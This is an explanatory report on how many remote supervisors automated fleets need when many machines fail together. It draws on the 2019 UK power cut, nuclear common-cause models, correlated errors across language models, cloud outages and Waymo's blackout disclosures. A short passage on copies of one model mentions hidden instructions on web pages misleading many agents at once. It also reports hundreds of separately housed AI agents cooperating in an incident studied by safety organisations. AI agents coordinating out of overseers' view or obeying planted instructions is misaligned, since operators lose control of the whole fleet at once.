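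Some call-in staff will not come, so a company has to call more people than it needs. Reserve power providers fell short in a similar way during Britain's power cut of August 2019. Those that had to respond within ten seconds delivered 17% less than they should have, and those with 30 seconds delivered 14% less. Ofgem, the energy regulator, doubted that full delivery would have prevented the power cut, but it criticised the grid operator for lacking a robust way to check what providers delivered. If 17% of call-in staff also failed to come, a company that needs 36 would have to call 44. A surprise drill would give the company a better estimate of its own shortfall.

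The event can also disable a backup. In 2019, load shedding disconnected some of the sites that were supplying reserve. It also cut off water pumping stations whose backup power supplies did not start automatically, and several thousand customers had trouble with their running water.

The planner should check that each backup would still work in the particular design event. A second supervision centre is no help in a software failure if both centres use the same sign-in service, or in a network failure if both depend on the same telecoms provider. A spare control room in the same building is useless after a fire. Off-duty staff who live in the blacked-out area may not receive the call, or may be stuck in the same traffic as the vehicles. Even separate sites can share a design error, a concern Bell raises about identical control software at many points on the grid.

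Several sites may also rely on the same reserve staff. An older North American standard, reproduced in NERC (2013), barred grid authorities from counting the same capacity as reserve more than once. Suppose two cities each have the worked example's fleet and both list the same 36 agency workers as backup. The arrangement works if a fault hits only one city. If a bad update hits both and each gets 18 workers, staff in each city can do only 420 of the 600 minutes of work before the deadline. About 180 machines in each city are then still waiting at the deadline.

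### Stopped machines, site visits and restarts

A safe stop gives staff more time only if the stopped state is harmless. D can be 60 for a paused AI agent, but for a car stopped in front of an ambulance it has to reflect the danger to the patient.

The Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) describes a good example of a shared failure. During a power cut, the grid frequency stayed below 49 Hz for about 33 seconds, and in that time safety software shut down 29 trains of two related types around London. Control staff told drivers by radio how to reset them, and seven trains recovered. The other 22 ran a newer software version, and only a technician with a laptop could unlock them. The company sent 18 technicians immediately and mobilised more within the hour, but there were too few for the number of trains, some of which were hard to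 reach. Staff evacuated passengers from 30 trains, including at least one stuck behind the others, and full service took up to 24 hours to return.

Siemens, the manufacturer, had introduced the stricter lock because drivers could clear the old one without knowing the cause, and might then restore power to a dangerous electrical fault. Most such faults affect one train at a time, so a technician's visit is a reasonable precaution. A drop in grid frequency affects every train at once, and the designers seem to have given this little weight. Siemens later accepted that low frequency should not have triggered the permanent lock. A planner who reviews safe stops one machine at a time could easily approve a similar design.

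The staff formula also applies to technicians, but for them it matters more that visits can't be split. Suppose 30 machines each need a 30-minute visit within an hour. Two visits fill a technician's hour, so 15 technicians would be enough if travel took no time. With any travel, each has time for only one visit, so the company needs 30 technicians, all of whom must arrive within half an hour. Delays in the remote queue also reduce the time available. With ten supervisors, a machine at the end of the queue waits more than an hour before anybody learns that it needs a visit.

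A long recovery can outlast a shift. Suppose 200 vehicles each need 45 minutes of a technician's time, including travel. That is 150 hours of work, or ten hours for a team of 15. If the failure comes six hours into an eight-hour shift, the team can do 30 hours of work before the shift ends, leaving 160 vehicles for the next one. The company may want to call in the night shift early, but those technicians will then tire earlier too. The planner can count each person's hours only once, either as call-in time or as part of the next shift.

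The formula also leaves out breaks, which is reasonable for ten minutes of work but unrealistic for a whole night. If everyone takes a ten-minute break each hour, a team of 24 does the work of 20. Tired people also probably work more slowly and make more mistakes.

Restarting all the machines together can create a second surge. In 2019 two local electricity networks reconnected customers before the operator told them to, which according to Ofgem could have jeopardised the recovery. Suppose all 600 machines in the worked example restart at once and one in ten immediately asks for help again. The ordinary load is back at 5, so five supervisors are free, and the last of the 60 requests waits 11 minutes. If the company instead restarts 100 machines every three minutes, each group makes ten requests and none waits much more than a minute. The restart then takes about 17 minutes instead of 12.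 Bell similarly suggests that household devices responding to the same electricity price each wait a short, random time before switching.

### Reducing the number of requests

A company can also prepare for a shared failure by designing its machines to need help less often. If 90% of the affected machines can proceed unaided, only 60 of the 600 need help. The other 540 still send ordinary requests, so b is 4.7 instead of 2. Meeting a 10-minute deadline then takes 4.7 + 60/10 = 10.7, or about 11 supervisors, instead of 62. Waymo changed its software in this direction after the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

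The drawback is that people check fewer decisions. If the machines would usually have decided correctly without help, the company loses little. But if 1% of the 540 make a mistake that a supervisor would have caught, the change causes five or six mistakes in the same few minutes, perhaps all of the same kind. Whether this is better than a long queue depends on how much harm a wrong decision does compared with a stopped machine. An extra supervisor costs money but does not create this risk.

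Grid operators also make the design event smaller. On the day of the 2019 power cut, the operator had already paid to reduce the output of the generators near Hull to 969 MW, partly so that their loss would not trip small generators elsewhere. For a fleet, the nearest equivalent is to release software to a small part of the fleet at a time. This doesn't limit the effect of a blackout, so the blackout may become the design event.

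One answer can sometimes serve many machines, as when the railway's control staff broadcast a single message to all the drivers. A supervisor who confirms once that the signals on a street are out could release every car waiting there. This saves much staff time, but a wrong answer would also reach every car.

### Fleet limits and the cost of idle staff

The same inequality gives the largest fleet that a fixed team can support. Let F be the fleet size, s the share of machines that a shared failure affects, and r the ordinary request rate per machine per minute. Then M is sF and b is (1 − s)Frw, and solving for F gives:

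F ≤ N / (w[(1 − s)r + s/D])

In the worked example, s is 0.6 and r is 0.005.

| Deadline for the event | Supervisors needed for 1,000 machines | Largest fleet for ten supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Finish all within 75 minutes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Finish all within 60 minutes | 12 | 833 |
| Finish all within 30 minutes | 22 | 454 |
| Finish all within 10 minutes | 62 | 161 |
| Start all within 30 seconds | 602 | 16 |

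These limits assume that the event grows with the fleet, as it would with an update sent to every machine. With a 30-minute deadline, each extra supervisor then supports about 45 more machines. If the design event is instead a local blackout that affects 600 machines regardless of fleet size, 20 supervisors cover the event and each additional one covers the ordinary load of another 200 machines.

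Keeping everybody on duty is expensive. A post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and sickness. Going from ten supervisors to 22 takes about 50 more employees. If the design event happens once a year, the company pays for some 105,000 extra hours to get six hours of additional work during the event. On an ordinary day, the 22 supervisors are busy 23% of the time. They could spend the rest training or reviewing old cases, which recovers some of the cost as long as they can stop immediately.

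Returns diminish quickly on the grid. From NESO's figures, the first 200 MW of extra fast reserve costs £3.2 million a year and prevents about one drop below 49.2 Hz per decade. The next 200 MW costs the same and prevents about one per century. Neither addition does much to prevent the largest events. With the first 200 MW, drops to 48.8 Hz, where load shedding begins, would be expected every 30 years instead of every 26. Covering every simultaneous loss in NESO's model would add about £20 million a year to a bill of £170 million, and would at times need up to 3,000 MW of fast reserve, far more than the market can supply. A fleet's costs will differ, but a company that has already covered its design event will probably gain more from better safe stops and a tested order of priority than from more reserve supervisors.

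## Studies of how many systems fail together

A planner can't estimate the design event from ordinary failure rates. Suppose each of 1,000 machines has a 1% chance of failing in any given hour. If the machines fail independently, an average of 10 fail per hour, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1. An hour with 30 or more failures would occur about once every 550 years, but a shared cause can stop 600 of the machines in a minute.

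### The beta-factor model

Nuclear power stations have a similar problem with their backup equipment. A station has several emergency diesel generators so that the others can start if one does not, but one delivery of bad fuel could stop them all. The beta-factor model divides each generator's failures into two parts. If a generator fails to start with probability Q, a share β of that probability comes from causes that it has in common with the other generators, and the rest comes from causes of its own. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, describes this as the most basic model of its kind. It assumes that the common cause disables every component in the group. For two generators:

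probability that both fail = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If each generator fails in 1% of attempts (Q) and 10% of those failures come from a common cause (β), two generators both fail about once in 925 attempts. If their failures were independent, both would fail once in 10,000. With two more generators, all four would still fail about once in 1,000 attempts, because extra generators don't protect against the common cause.

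To estimate β, engineers need records of failures and their causes. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Idaho National Laboratory maintain a database of common-cause failures. Analysts search the failure reports that plants submit, identify events in which several components failed together, code each event, and calculate the parameters. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* explains that the 2020 update used the most recent 15 years of data to reflect recent performance.

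A single country has too few common-cause failures to cover all the ways equipment can fail together, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*. Several countries have therefore pooled their records since 1994. The shortage of data also affects research on estimation methods. Kelly and Hemphill (1988), in *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*, compared the beta factor with four alternatives using simulated data that they made sparse to match real records.

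The model suits a group of four generators better than a fleet of 1,000 machines. If the fleet above also has one shared failure of 600 machines a year, that event accounts for 600 of about 88,300 yearly failures, so β is 0.7%. Because the model allows only total failures, it represents this event as a failure of all 1,000 machines about every 20 months. The average number of failures is right, but the modelled event is too large and too rare. If the planner uses data from a year without a shared failure, β is zero and the model gives no reason to keep a reserve.

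Kelly and Hemphill's comparison includes a more flexible method, the binomial failure rate, in which shocks arrive at a certain rate and each component then fails with probability p. With p at 0.6, a shock stops about 600 of the 1,000 machines, give or take 15. This is closer to what a fleet needs, but p depends on the cause, so data from a blackout can't be used to estimate p for a bad update. Idaho National Laboratory also publishes "alpha factors", which are the shares of failure events that disable exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. A group of four needs four such numbers, but a fleet of 1,000 would need 1,000, and there would be no data for nearly all of them.

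Choosing a different model cannot make up for having observed no shared failures. If a shared failure happens once a year on average, a fleet still has a 5% chance of going three years without one, so three years without a shared failure is weak evidence that the average rate is lower than once a year.

### Separately written programs

A company could try to make the design event smaller by running different software on different machines. A programming mistake would then stop only part of the fleet, as long as the programs don't all share it. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two American universities in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification, without discussing it with the others. The researchers accepted each program only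 after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on one million random test cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that the number would have been about 127 if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

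Some of the shared mistakes came from the mathematics of the problem. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can test whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The common faults the researchers first examined all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher does not explain them. Knight and Leveson caution that they tested only one application, with programs of about 300 to 1,000 lines. They concluded that the benefit of multiple versions may be smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently, but not that multiple versions are useless.

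In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They accepted 48 programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Of the pairs in which programs from different agents both had failures, more than half failed on exactly the same tests.

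Using different versions still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million tests to 131 when three programs voted. For a fleet, this suggests that a mix of programs may reduce shared failures, but that a difficult situation can still stop machines with different software at the same time. The evidence comes from a single specification and does not cover network or power failures.

### Errors that different AI models share

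Larger studies have tested many language models on the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random. For another 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a fleet operator can't expect those mistakes to be less correlated.

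Models' errors can overlap even more in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, among 15 models, those that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

These results matter for staffing if a company uses a second model to check the first, in the hope that fewer problems will reach a supervisor. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they do so with individual error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the joint rate is:

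p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In tests of simple classifiers that read the internal activations of 15 models, pairs from different model families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 within a family. The joint error rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. About half of the joint errors come from the first term, which switching families does not reduce unless the new model is also more accurate.

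Adding models to a panel helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

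The design event depends on the rare cases in which nearly everything fails, and average correlations predict those cases poorly. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted 2.3%. The observed figure comes from only 17 problems and has a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all members of a group fail together.

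In the fleet of 1,000 machines, a planner also could not tell from the correlation alone how many machines might stop at once. If a yearly event stops 600 of them at random, the correlation between any two machines is only about 0.004. A failure probability that varies between 0.4% in quiet hours and 1.6% in busy ones produces nearly the same correlation, but more than 40 machines would practically never stop in the same hour.

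These percentages can't be used directly in the staff calculation. The studies gave every model the same questions, often hard ones, whereas machines in a fleet mostly meet different situations. They also counted wrong answers, and a machine that is confidently wrong doesn't request help. Still, the results show that a company that divides 600 machines equally among three models can't assume a confusing situation will stop only 200 of them.

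### Copies of one model

A fleet that runs copies of a single AI model is the extreme case of systems that can fail together. All copies have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds, so they have the same weaknesses. They usually receive the same update and depend on the same provider. If a misleading input reaches all of them, such as an error in a shared map or hidden instructions on a popular web page, it will probably mislead most of them. Their responses still vary somewhat because a model's output is partly random and each machine has different surroundings.

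Randomness provides little protection against shared failures. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs in groups that voted on each answer. Groups of five achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was 24%. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on typical ones. This is discouraging for fleets because shared failures often begin in conditions the machines rarely meet. Several of the models were small or old, and the researchers left out very easy and very hard problems, so the exact percentages may not carry over to current systems.

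Copies can also act together. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many hundreds of separately housed AI agents cooperated in an incident that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated.

### Outages at shared providers

Different software does not help if it all runs on the same service. On November 23, 2026, requests to all of Anthropic's current Claude models began producing errors at the same time. IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) recorded problems for 1 hour and 18 minutes, although Anthropic deployed a fix after about 18 minutes. A company that used one Claude model for its agents and another as a backup could have had trouble with both. The service did not fail completely, so some requests probably still succeeded.

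Ten days earlier, an outage at Microsoft had made the connector between Claude and Microsoft 365 fail for most requests, according to McNeal (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude is experiencing a widespread outage, causing elevated errors*. A separate fault then disrupted Claude's website, programming interface and coding tool together. An agent that needed both companies' services to finish a task could have stopped in either outage, even if its operator had a contract with only one of them.

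In *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, Haranas (2026) attributes the Microsoft outage, which disrupted services for more than 24 hours, to a combination of a recent server update, a bug that overloaded the servers and a capacity shortage from an unrelated problem. A planner who considered each cause separately would have underestimated the event.

Other outages on the list were partial. In February a cleanup program at Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for other companies, treated an empty value as an instruction to delete everything. It withdrew about a quarter of the address blocks in one service before engineers stopped it. In October a cable fault cut the main power supply to one of Google's three data-centre zones in London, and a mistake in the power control logic delayed recovery. A company with machines spread evenly across the zones might have lost a third of them. Several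 sites can also fail together, as in March, when drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

These cases show what kinds of events are plausible and what share of customers they can affect. They do not show how often such events would occur in any particular fleet, because Haranas chose the year's largest outages among providers with very many customers.

### Choosing the design event

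The planner can start by listing everything that many machines share, such as the software version, the AI model and its provider, the mobile network, the power supply, the map data and the weather in each city. Tracing each dependency at least one step beyond the direct supplier is worthwhile, since the Microsoft outage reached Claude users through a connector. The list should also include backups, because a backup system in air traffic control failed along with its primary.

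For each entry, the planner then estimates how many machines would need help, how quickly their requests would arrive and how much staff time each request would take. A slower onset gives staff longer to work. If M requests arrive evenly over T minutes, each takes w minutes of staff time, and staff must finish each within D minutes of its arrival, they have T + D minutes to handle them all. The event therefore needs at least Mw/(T + D) free supervisors, beyond those busy with ordinary requests.

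The table applies this to the fleet of 1,000 machines with a 30-minute deadline. The figures are invented, apart from the 600 requests from the worked example.

| Shared cause | Machines that need help | Onset | Staff time per request | Free supervisors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage at the AI provider | 1,000 | At once | 12 seconds | 7 |
| City blackout | 600 | At once | 1 minute | 20 |
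| Faulty update, as machines install it | 300 | Over 2 hours | 3 minutes | 6 |
| Flash flood | 90 | At once | 5 minutes | 15 |

The provider outage stops the most machines, but most of them need only a quick check before resuming, so seven supervisors can handle it. The blackout needs the most staff, which makes it the design event. This ranking depends on handling times. If each flooded machine takes ten minutes instead of five, the flood needs 30 supervisors and becomes the design event, though it affects only 9% of the fleet. Field technicians need a separate calculation, and their design event may well be the flood even if the supervisors' is the blackout.

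A company can improve some of these estimates with a small test, such as disconnecting 50 machines from one service in a safe place and counting how many request help. If 30 do, the best estimate for the fleet is 600, with a 95% confidence range of roughly 460 to 740. The test would still miss effects that appear only at full scale, such as stopped vehicles blocking one another. The planner should also look for causes that tend to occur together. For example, a blackout may disable the mobile network an hour later, when the network's backup batteries run out, leaving machines unable to receive the advice they were waiting for.

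Testing and past records cannot establish that very large events are rare enough. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when the required failure rate is extremely low. The same difficulty arises for fleets at much less extreme rates. To be 95% confident that a whole-fleet failure happens less than once a century, a company would need about 300 years without one. Ten companies could pool 300 fleet-years of data in three decades, but only if their fleets were similar and did not depend on the same providers. By then, each company would also have replaced its software many times, so its early data would come from software it no longer used.

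Records are even less useful for deliberate attacks, since an attacker can choose a target because many machines depend on it. A planner can still estimate how many machines such an attack would stop and how much work the stoppage would create. The decision to treat the attack as credible and pay for the staff depends on how much risk the company and the public will accept.

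## What average response times and incident durations can show

Companies that run automated fleets usually describe their supervisors' performance with averages, such as the mean time to answer a request or the mean length of an incident. These figures describe ordinary work well but are poor evidence about shared failures, because a fleet can have excellent averages in a year when hundreds of its machines waited more than half an hour for help.

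### One bad event in a year of requests

The 1,000 machines in the worked example send 300 requests an hour, or about 2.63 million a year. The mean wait is 0.4 seconds by the Erlang formulas. When the shared failure makes 600 machines request help at once, the eight free supervisors need 75 minutes to handle all the requests. The waits range from zero to 74 minutes, with a mean of 37 minutes.

The 600 machines wait a total of 22,200 minutes, or 1.33 million seconds. Spread over 2.63 million requests, this raises the yearly mean from 0.4 to 0.9 seconds. A manager would probably attribute the increase to a busy summer. Average handling time does not change, because it excludes the wait.

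Percentiles often reveal problems that a mean does not, but this event involves only 0.02% of the year's requests. The 99.9th percentile, the wait that one request in 1,000 exceeds, rises only from 43 to 46 seconds. If the company had promised to pick up 99.9% of requests within a minute, it would keep that promise even in a year with three such failures. The 99.99th percentile rises from 71 seconds to about 42 minutes, but in a fleet ten times as large, the same 600 requests would be too small a share to change it much.

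The result depends heavily on the period over which the company averages:

| Period that includes the failure | Mean wait |
|---|---|
| Year | 0.9 seconds |
| Month | 6.5 seconds |
| Day | just under 3 minutes |
| Hour after the failure begins | 31 minutes |

### How the peak drops out of the figures

A mean response time gives every request the same weight, regardless of when it arrived. If 600 cars each waited 37 minutes for a response, the yearly mean would be the same whether they all waited at once or separately, about one every 15 hours. Traffic can usually get around one stopped car, but 600 stopped in the same district at once could keep fire engines out.

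Durations have the same weakness. Suppose technicians deal with 60 incidents in ten hours and each incident lasts ten minutes. If the incidents come one after another, one technician on the spot can handle them all. If they all start at 5 p.m., keeping to ten minutes each takes 60 technicians. A result from queueing theory called Little's law gives the link between durations and the number of open incidents:

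average number open = arrival rate × average duration

In both cases, 6 incidents an hour × an average duration of 1/6 of an hour gives an average of one open incident. The maximum number open at once is one in the first case and 60 in the second, but the average duration does not show this difference.

During San Francisco's blackout of December 2025, 911 dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m., according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing on behalf of the city's emergency services. The calls lasted 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, a mean of about 5 minutes each. But one call lasted 53 minutes, a third of the total, and the other 30 averaged less than three and a half minutes. By Little's law, about half a call was open at any moment on average. That average is consistent with one dispatcher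 on the line at a time, or with several on hold together during the worst half hour.

The blackout calls were shorter than usual. *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that calls to Waymo from the city's traffic management centre have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024. Different offices made the two sets of calls, which may explain much of the difference. But callers who give up also lower the average, because a call abandoned after two minutes counts the same as one resolved in two minutes. The city says that dispatchers spent most of the blackout call time on hold. In an earlier emergency, on June 8, 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

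Leaving out unanswered requests can almost completely hide an overload. In the worked example, suppose the software drops any request still unanswered after ten minutes and the company's statistics cover only answered ones. Supervisors answer 80 requests with a mean wait of 4.5 minutes, and the other 520 are not counted. The event then adds less than a hundredth of a second to the yearly mean. A live display can also mislead. Half an hour into the failure, it would show a mean wait of 14.5 minutes for 240 answered requests, but that average would not yet include the 360 machines that had already waited 30 minutes.

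People also keep worse records when they are busy. The city found 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers its count of disruption to buses and trams far too low because staff prioritized running the service over keeping records. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo (2026) reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The city's and Waymo's counts measure different things, since ordinary traffic caused some of the stops and many probably disrupted nobody. Still, the city documented at least four cases in which emergency crews moved a vehicle, while Waymo knew of two.

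Other figures exclude the wait by definition. Senator Markey asked the seven companies for the average and worst-case time between a vehicle's request and the moment a person begins to deal with it. May Mobility and Nuro gave only the signal delay, while Waymo also gave a rough average for the whole response. The companies' letters contain no worst-case wait. Waymo adds that it judges its agents by correctness and handling time. These measures are fair to the agents, who do not control the queue, but they are of little use in deciding how many agents to employ.

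### The rule of three

Response times from calm periods don't show how well supervisors would handle a peak, however many requests they handle in those periods. Even the first hours of the blackout were calm. Some traffic signals were dark from noon, but Waymo says its vehicles had no notable trouble with them until about 5 p.m., when requests rose well above normal. An inspector who checked response times at 4 p.m. would probably have found nothing wrong.

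A planner can calculate how much a calm period proves. Suppose shared failures occur independently at an average rate of r a year. The probability of having none in n years is e^(−rn). If that probability is below 5%, the planner can reject the rate with 95% confidence. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is very nearly 3, so the highest rate still compatible with the record is:

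r ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if no shared failure has occurred in n years, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n a year. After five years without one, the limit is 0.6 a year, or one every 20 months. After a single quarter, it is 12 a year. If one failure has occurred in n years, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. These are upper limits, not best estimates, and other evidence, such as the local grid's history of blackouts, may show that the true rate is much lower.

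Because long waits come in batches, the sample size is the number of years observed, not the number of requests. Suppose a planner has one year of records, with 2.63 million requests and no wait longer than ten minutes. Those records are consistent with up to three shared failures a year, each of which could leave hundreds of machines waiting. If the planner treated the requests as independent trials, they would wrongly conclude that at most three requests a year wait that long.

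Data from past years are useful for estimating a surge only if the fleet stayed much the same. In February 2026, Waymo provided over 400,000 rides a week in six American cities. Hubbard (2026) calculates from CPUC data, in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, that by September it was providing about 357,000 a week in California alone. A quiet year with a small fleet is weak evidence about the surge a much larger fleet would produce.

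### What the companies have disclosed

Waymo has published more about its staffing than most of its competitors. In February 2026 it announced that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles a week. Seventy agents around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Even if they were never idle, they could give routine help for at most 1.8 minutes per ride, or one minute for every 5.7 miles. That is too little time for the agents to be driving the cars, which supports Waymo's account of its system. The agents spend even less time helping with driving, because they are sometimes idle and also handle jobs such as checking whether a vehicle is clean.

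Average response times and incident durations do not show how the team would cope with a surge. Suppose 600 vehicles send one-minute requests at once. If all 70 agents on duty are free and qualified, they finish in nine minutes. If only 20 are free, they need half an hour, and if only five are free, two hours. Waymo has not disclosed how busy its agents are, so any of these cases is possible.

Off-duty staff could help during a surge. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report on a March hearing before San Francisco's supervisors, reports that Waymo employs 70 remote operators, but Waymo's figure counts only those on duty. Filling 70 posts around the clock takes roughly 300 people on 40-hour weeks, so more than 200 are off duty at any moment. Waymo told Markey in a letter that it can deploy additional agents when needed, but not how many or how soon. At the hearing, its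 director of product management said the company analyses demand in detail and can add agents to match. Its incident-response manager could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges. Supervisor Myrna Melgar later called Waymo's support adequate for daily operation but not for disasters. The disclosed figures are consistent with her view, but they don't prove that the support is inadequate for disasters.

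The average response of "a matter of seconds" is also good evidence about routine work. But Waymo measures the time until advice is delivered, so the average covers only requests that an agent answered, which the company says are a small minority. The letter is dated two months after the blackout, and as the worked example shows, one evening of long delays may change such an average very little. Totals can also obscure delays. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reported that its vehicles had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, and acknowledged in the same paragraph that a backlog of requests had delayed responses.

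All seven companies withheld their intervention rates. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the public needs these rates to judge how autonomous the vehicles are. The companies' refusal is not evidence that the rates are high, but all of them rely on remote staff to some extent.

The companies give several reasons for keeping the figures private. Waymo considers the raw number of requests immaterial because its vehicles resolve most of them alone, and it says that requests per mile have fallen materially. It also argues that the figures would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. May Mobility objects that companies have no standard way to count, so comparisons could mislead, and Nuro says that details could create security vulnerabilities. The objection about counting is strong, since published figures for the robotaxi company Cruise differed by a factor of 1,000 or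 more depending on what counted as an intervention, but a common definition would solve much of that problem. The argument about competitors seems weaker for a past emergency, because a rival would learn little about Waymo's current software from the length of its queue on one night in 2025.

Waymo's conduct suggests that some disclosure is possible. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo withheld the number of stopped vehicles from the CPUC at a January 9 conference. The company released the count voluntarily three weeks later. The commission had also asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo gave no durations in its filing, reporting only that over 96% of the stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to report stoppages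 to the commission in some detail, but San Francisco can't see Waymo's reports because the company claims confidentiality for them.

Even if companies fully disclosed their request rates, outsiders would not know the peak. With a rate and a handling time, an outsider could calculate the offered load and check whether the normal shift is large enough. Waymo says in its letter that it tracks requests by city, time of day and projected mileage to staff adequately. Such data can predict a Saturday-night rush but not a blackout, which does not follow a daily pattern. Motional reports that unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. This is evidence of better software, but a share of interactions does not show how many there are or how many could come at once.

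### Records that would show a peak

A few other measures clearly distinguish an ordinary day from one with a shared failure. The table gives their approximate values for the worked example. A request counts as open until a supervisor has finished with it.

| Measure | Ordinary day | Day of the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mean handling time | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Most requests open at once | 17 | 600 |
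| Longest wait | 1 minute | 74 minutes |
| Time to clear the largest backlog | 2 to 3 minutes | 75 minutes |

A company can calculate the last three from logs it probably already has. It sorts the times when requests opened and closed, adds one for each opening and subtracts one for each closing. The running total is the number open, and its highest value is the peak. The log has to include requests that nobody answered, with the time when the machine stopped waiting or somebody moved it. The company should also report each event separately, because averaging the longest waits of 50 small incidents and one large one would again hide the large one.

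Sizing a reserve also requires a record of how many supervisors were available in each minute, because a roster overstates this. Most of May Mobility's remote staff work from 9:45 a.m. to 6 p.m., with 6 hours and 55 minutes of active time. If the ten supervisors in the worked example had the same breaks, an average of 8.4 would be at their desks. About 6.4 would be free for the shared failure, which would take them 94 minutes to clear instead of 75. Waymo lets tired agents log out at any time, and its software immediately stops sending them requests. This is a sensible protection against fatigue, but it makes the number on shift only a rough guide to the number answering requests. Where agents have different qualifications, the record should show how many were available for each type of request.

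The remaining evidence has to come from drills at full load, because a company can't wait for enough real failures. Since the blackout, Waymo has introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals and a way to mark a blacked-out region so that vehicles there ask less often. Both measures should help, but Waymo has not published how much they reduce the peak. It already trains agents on playbacks of recorded events, so it could replay the requests of December 20 to a normal evening shift without warning, while other staff covered the live fleet, and measure the longest wait and the time to clear the queue. It would have to simulate the same evening with the new software to find out how many requests the software prevents.

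San Francisco wants regulators to require joint tabletop exercises and, where a city requests them, on-road exercises, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. A tabletop exercise can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but it can't measure how many requests a team answers in ten minutes. A full-load drill should also count wrong answers. Markey's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. If agents clear 600 requests quickly by approving whatever the vehicles propose, response times will look excellent even though the checks achieve very little.

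## Experiments and simulator tests with supervisors

The staff calculation needs a handling time for requests that arrive together. Experiments might provide one, which records of quiet days can't. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (Bogg and Birrell, 2025) reports that two decades of research have produced estimates ranging from two to 12 for the number of robots, drones or cars one person can look after. It attributes much of the disagreement to studies that mixed watching the machines with solving their problems.

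### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns away. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time the operator then needs to get it working well again. Each robot takes up a fraction IE/(NT + IE) of the operator's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

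fan-out = (NT + IE)/IE = NT/IE + 1

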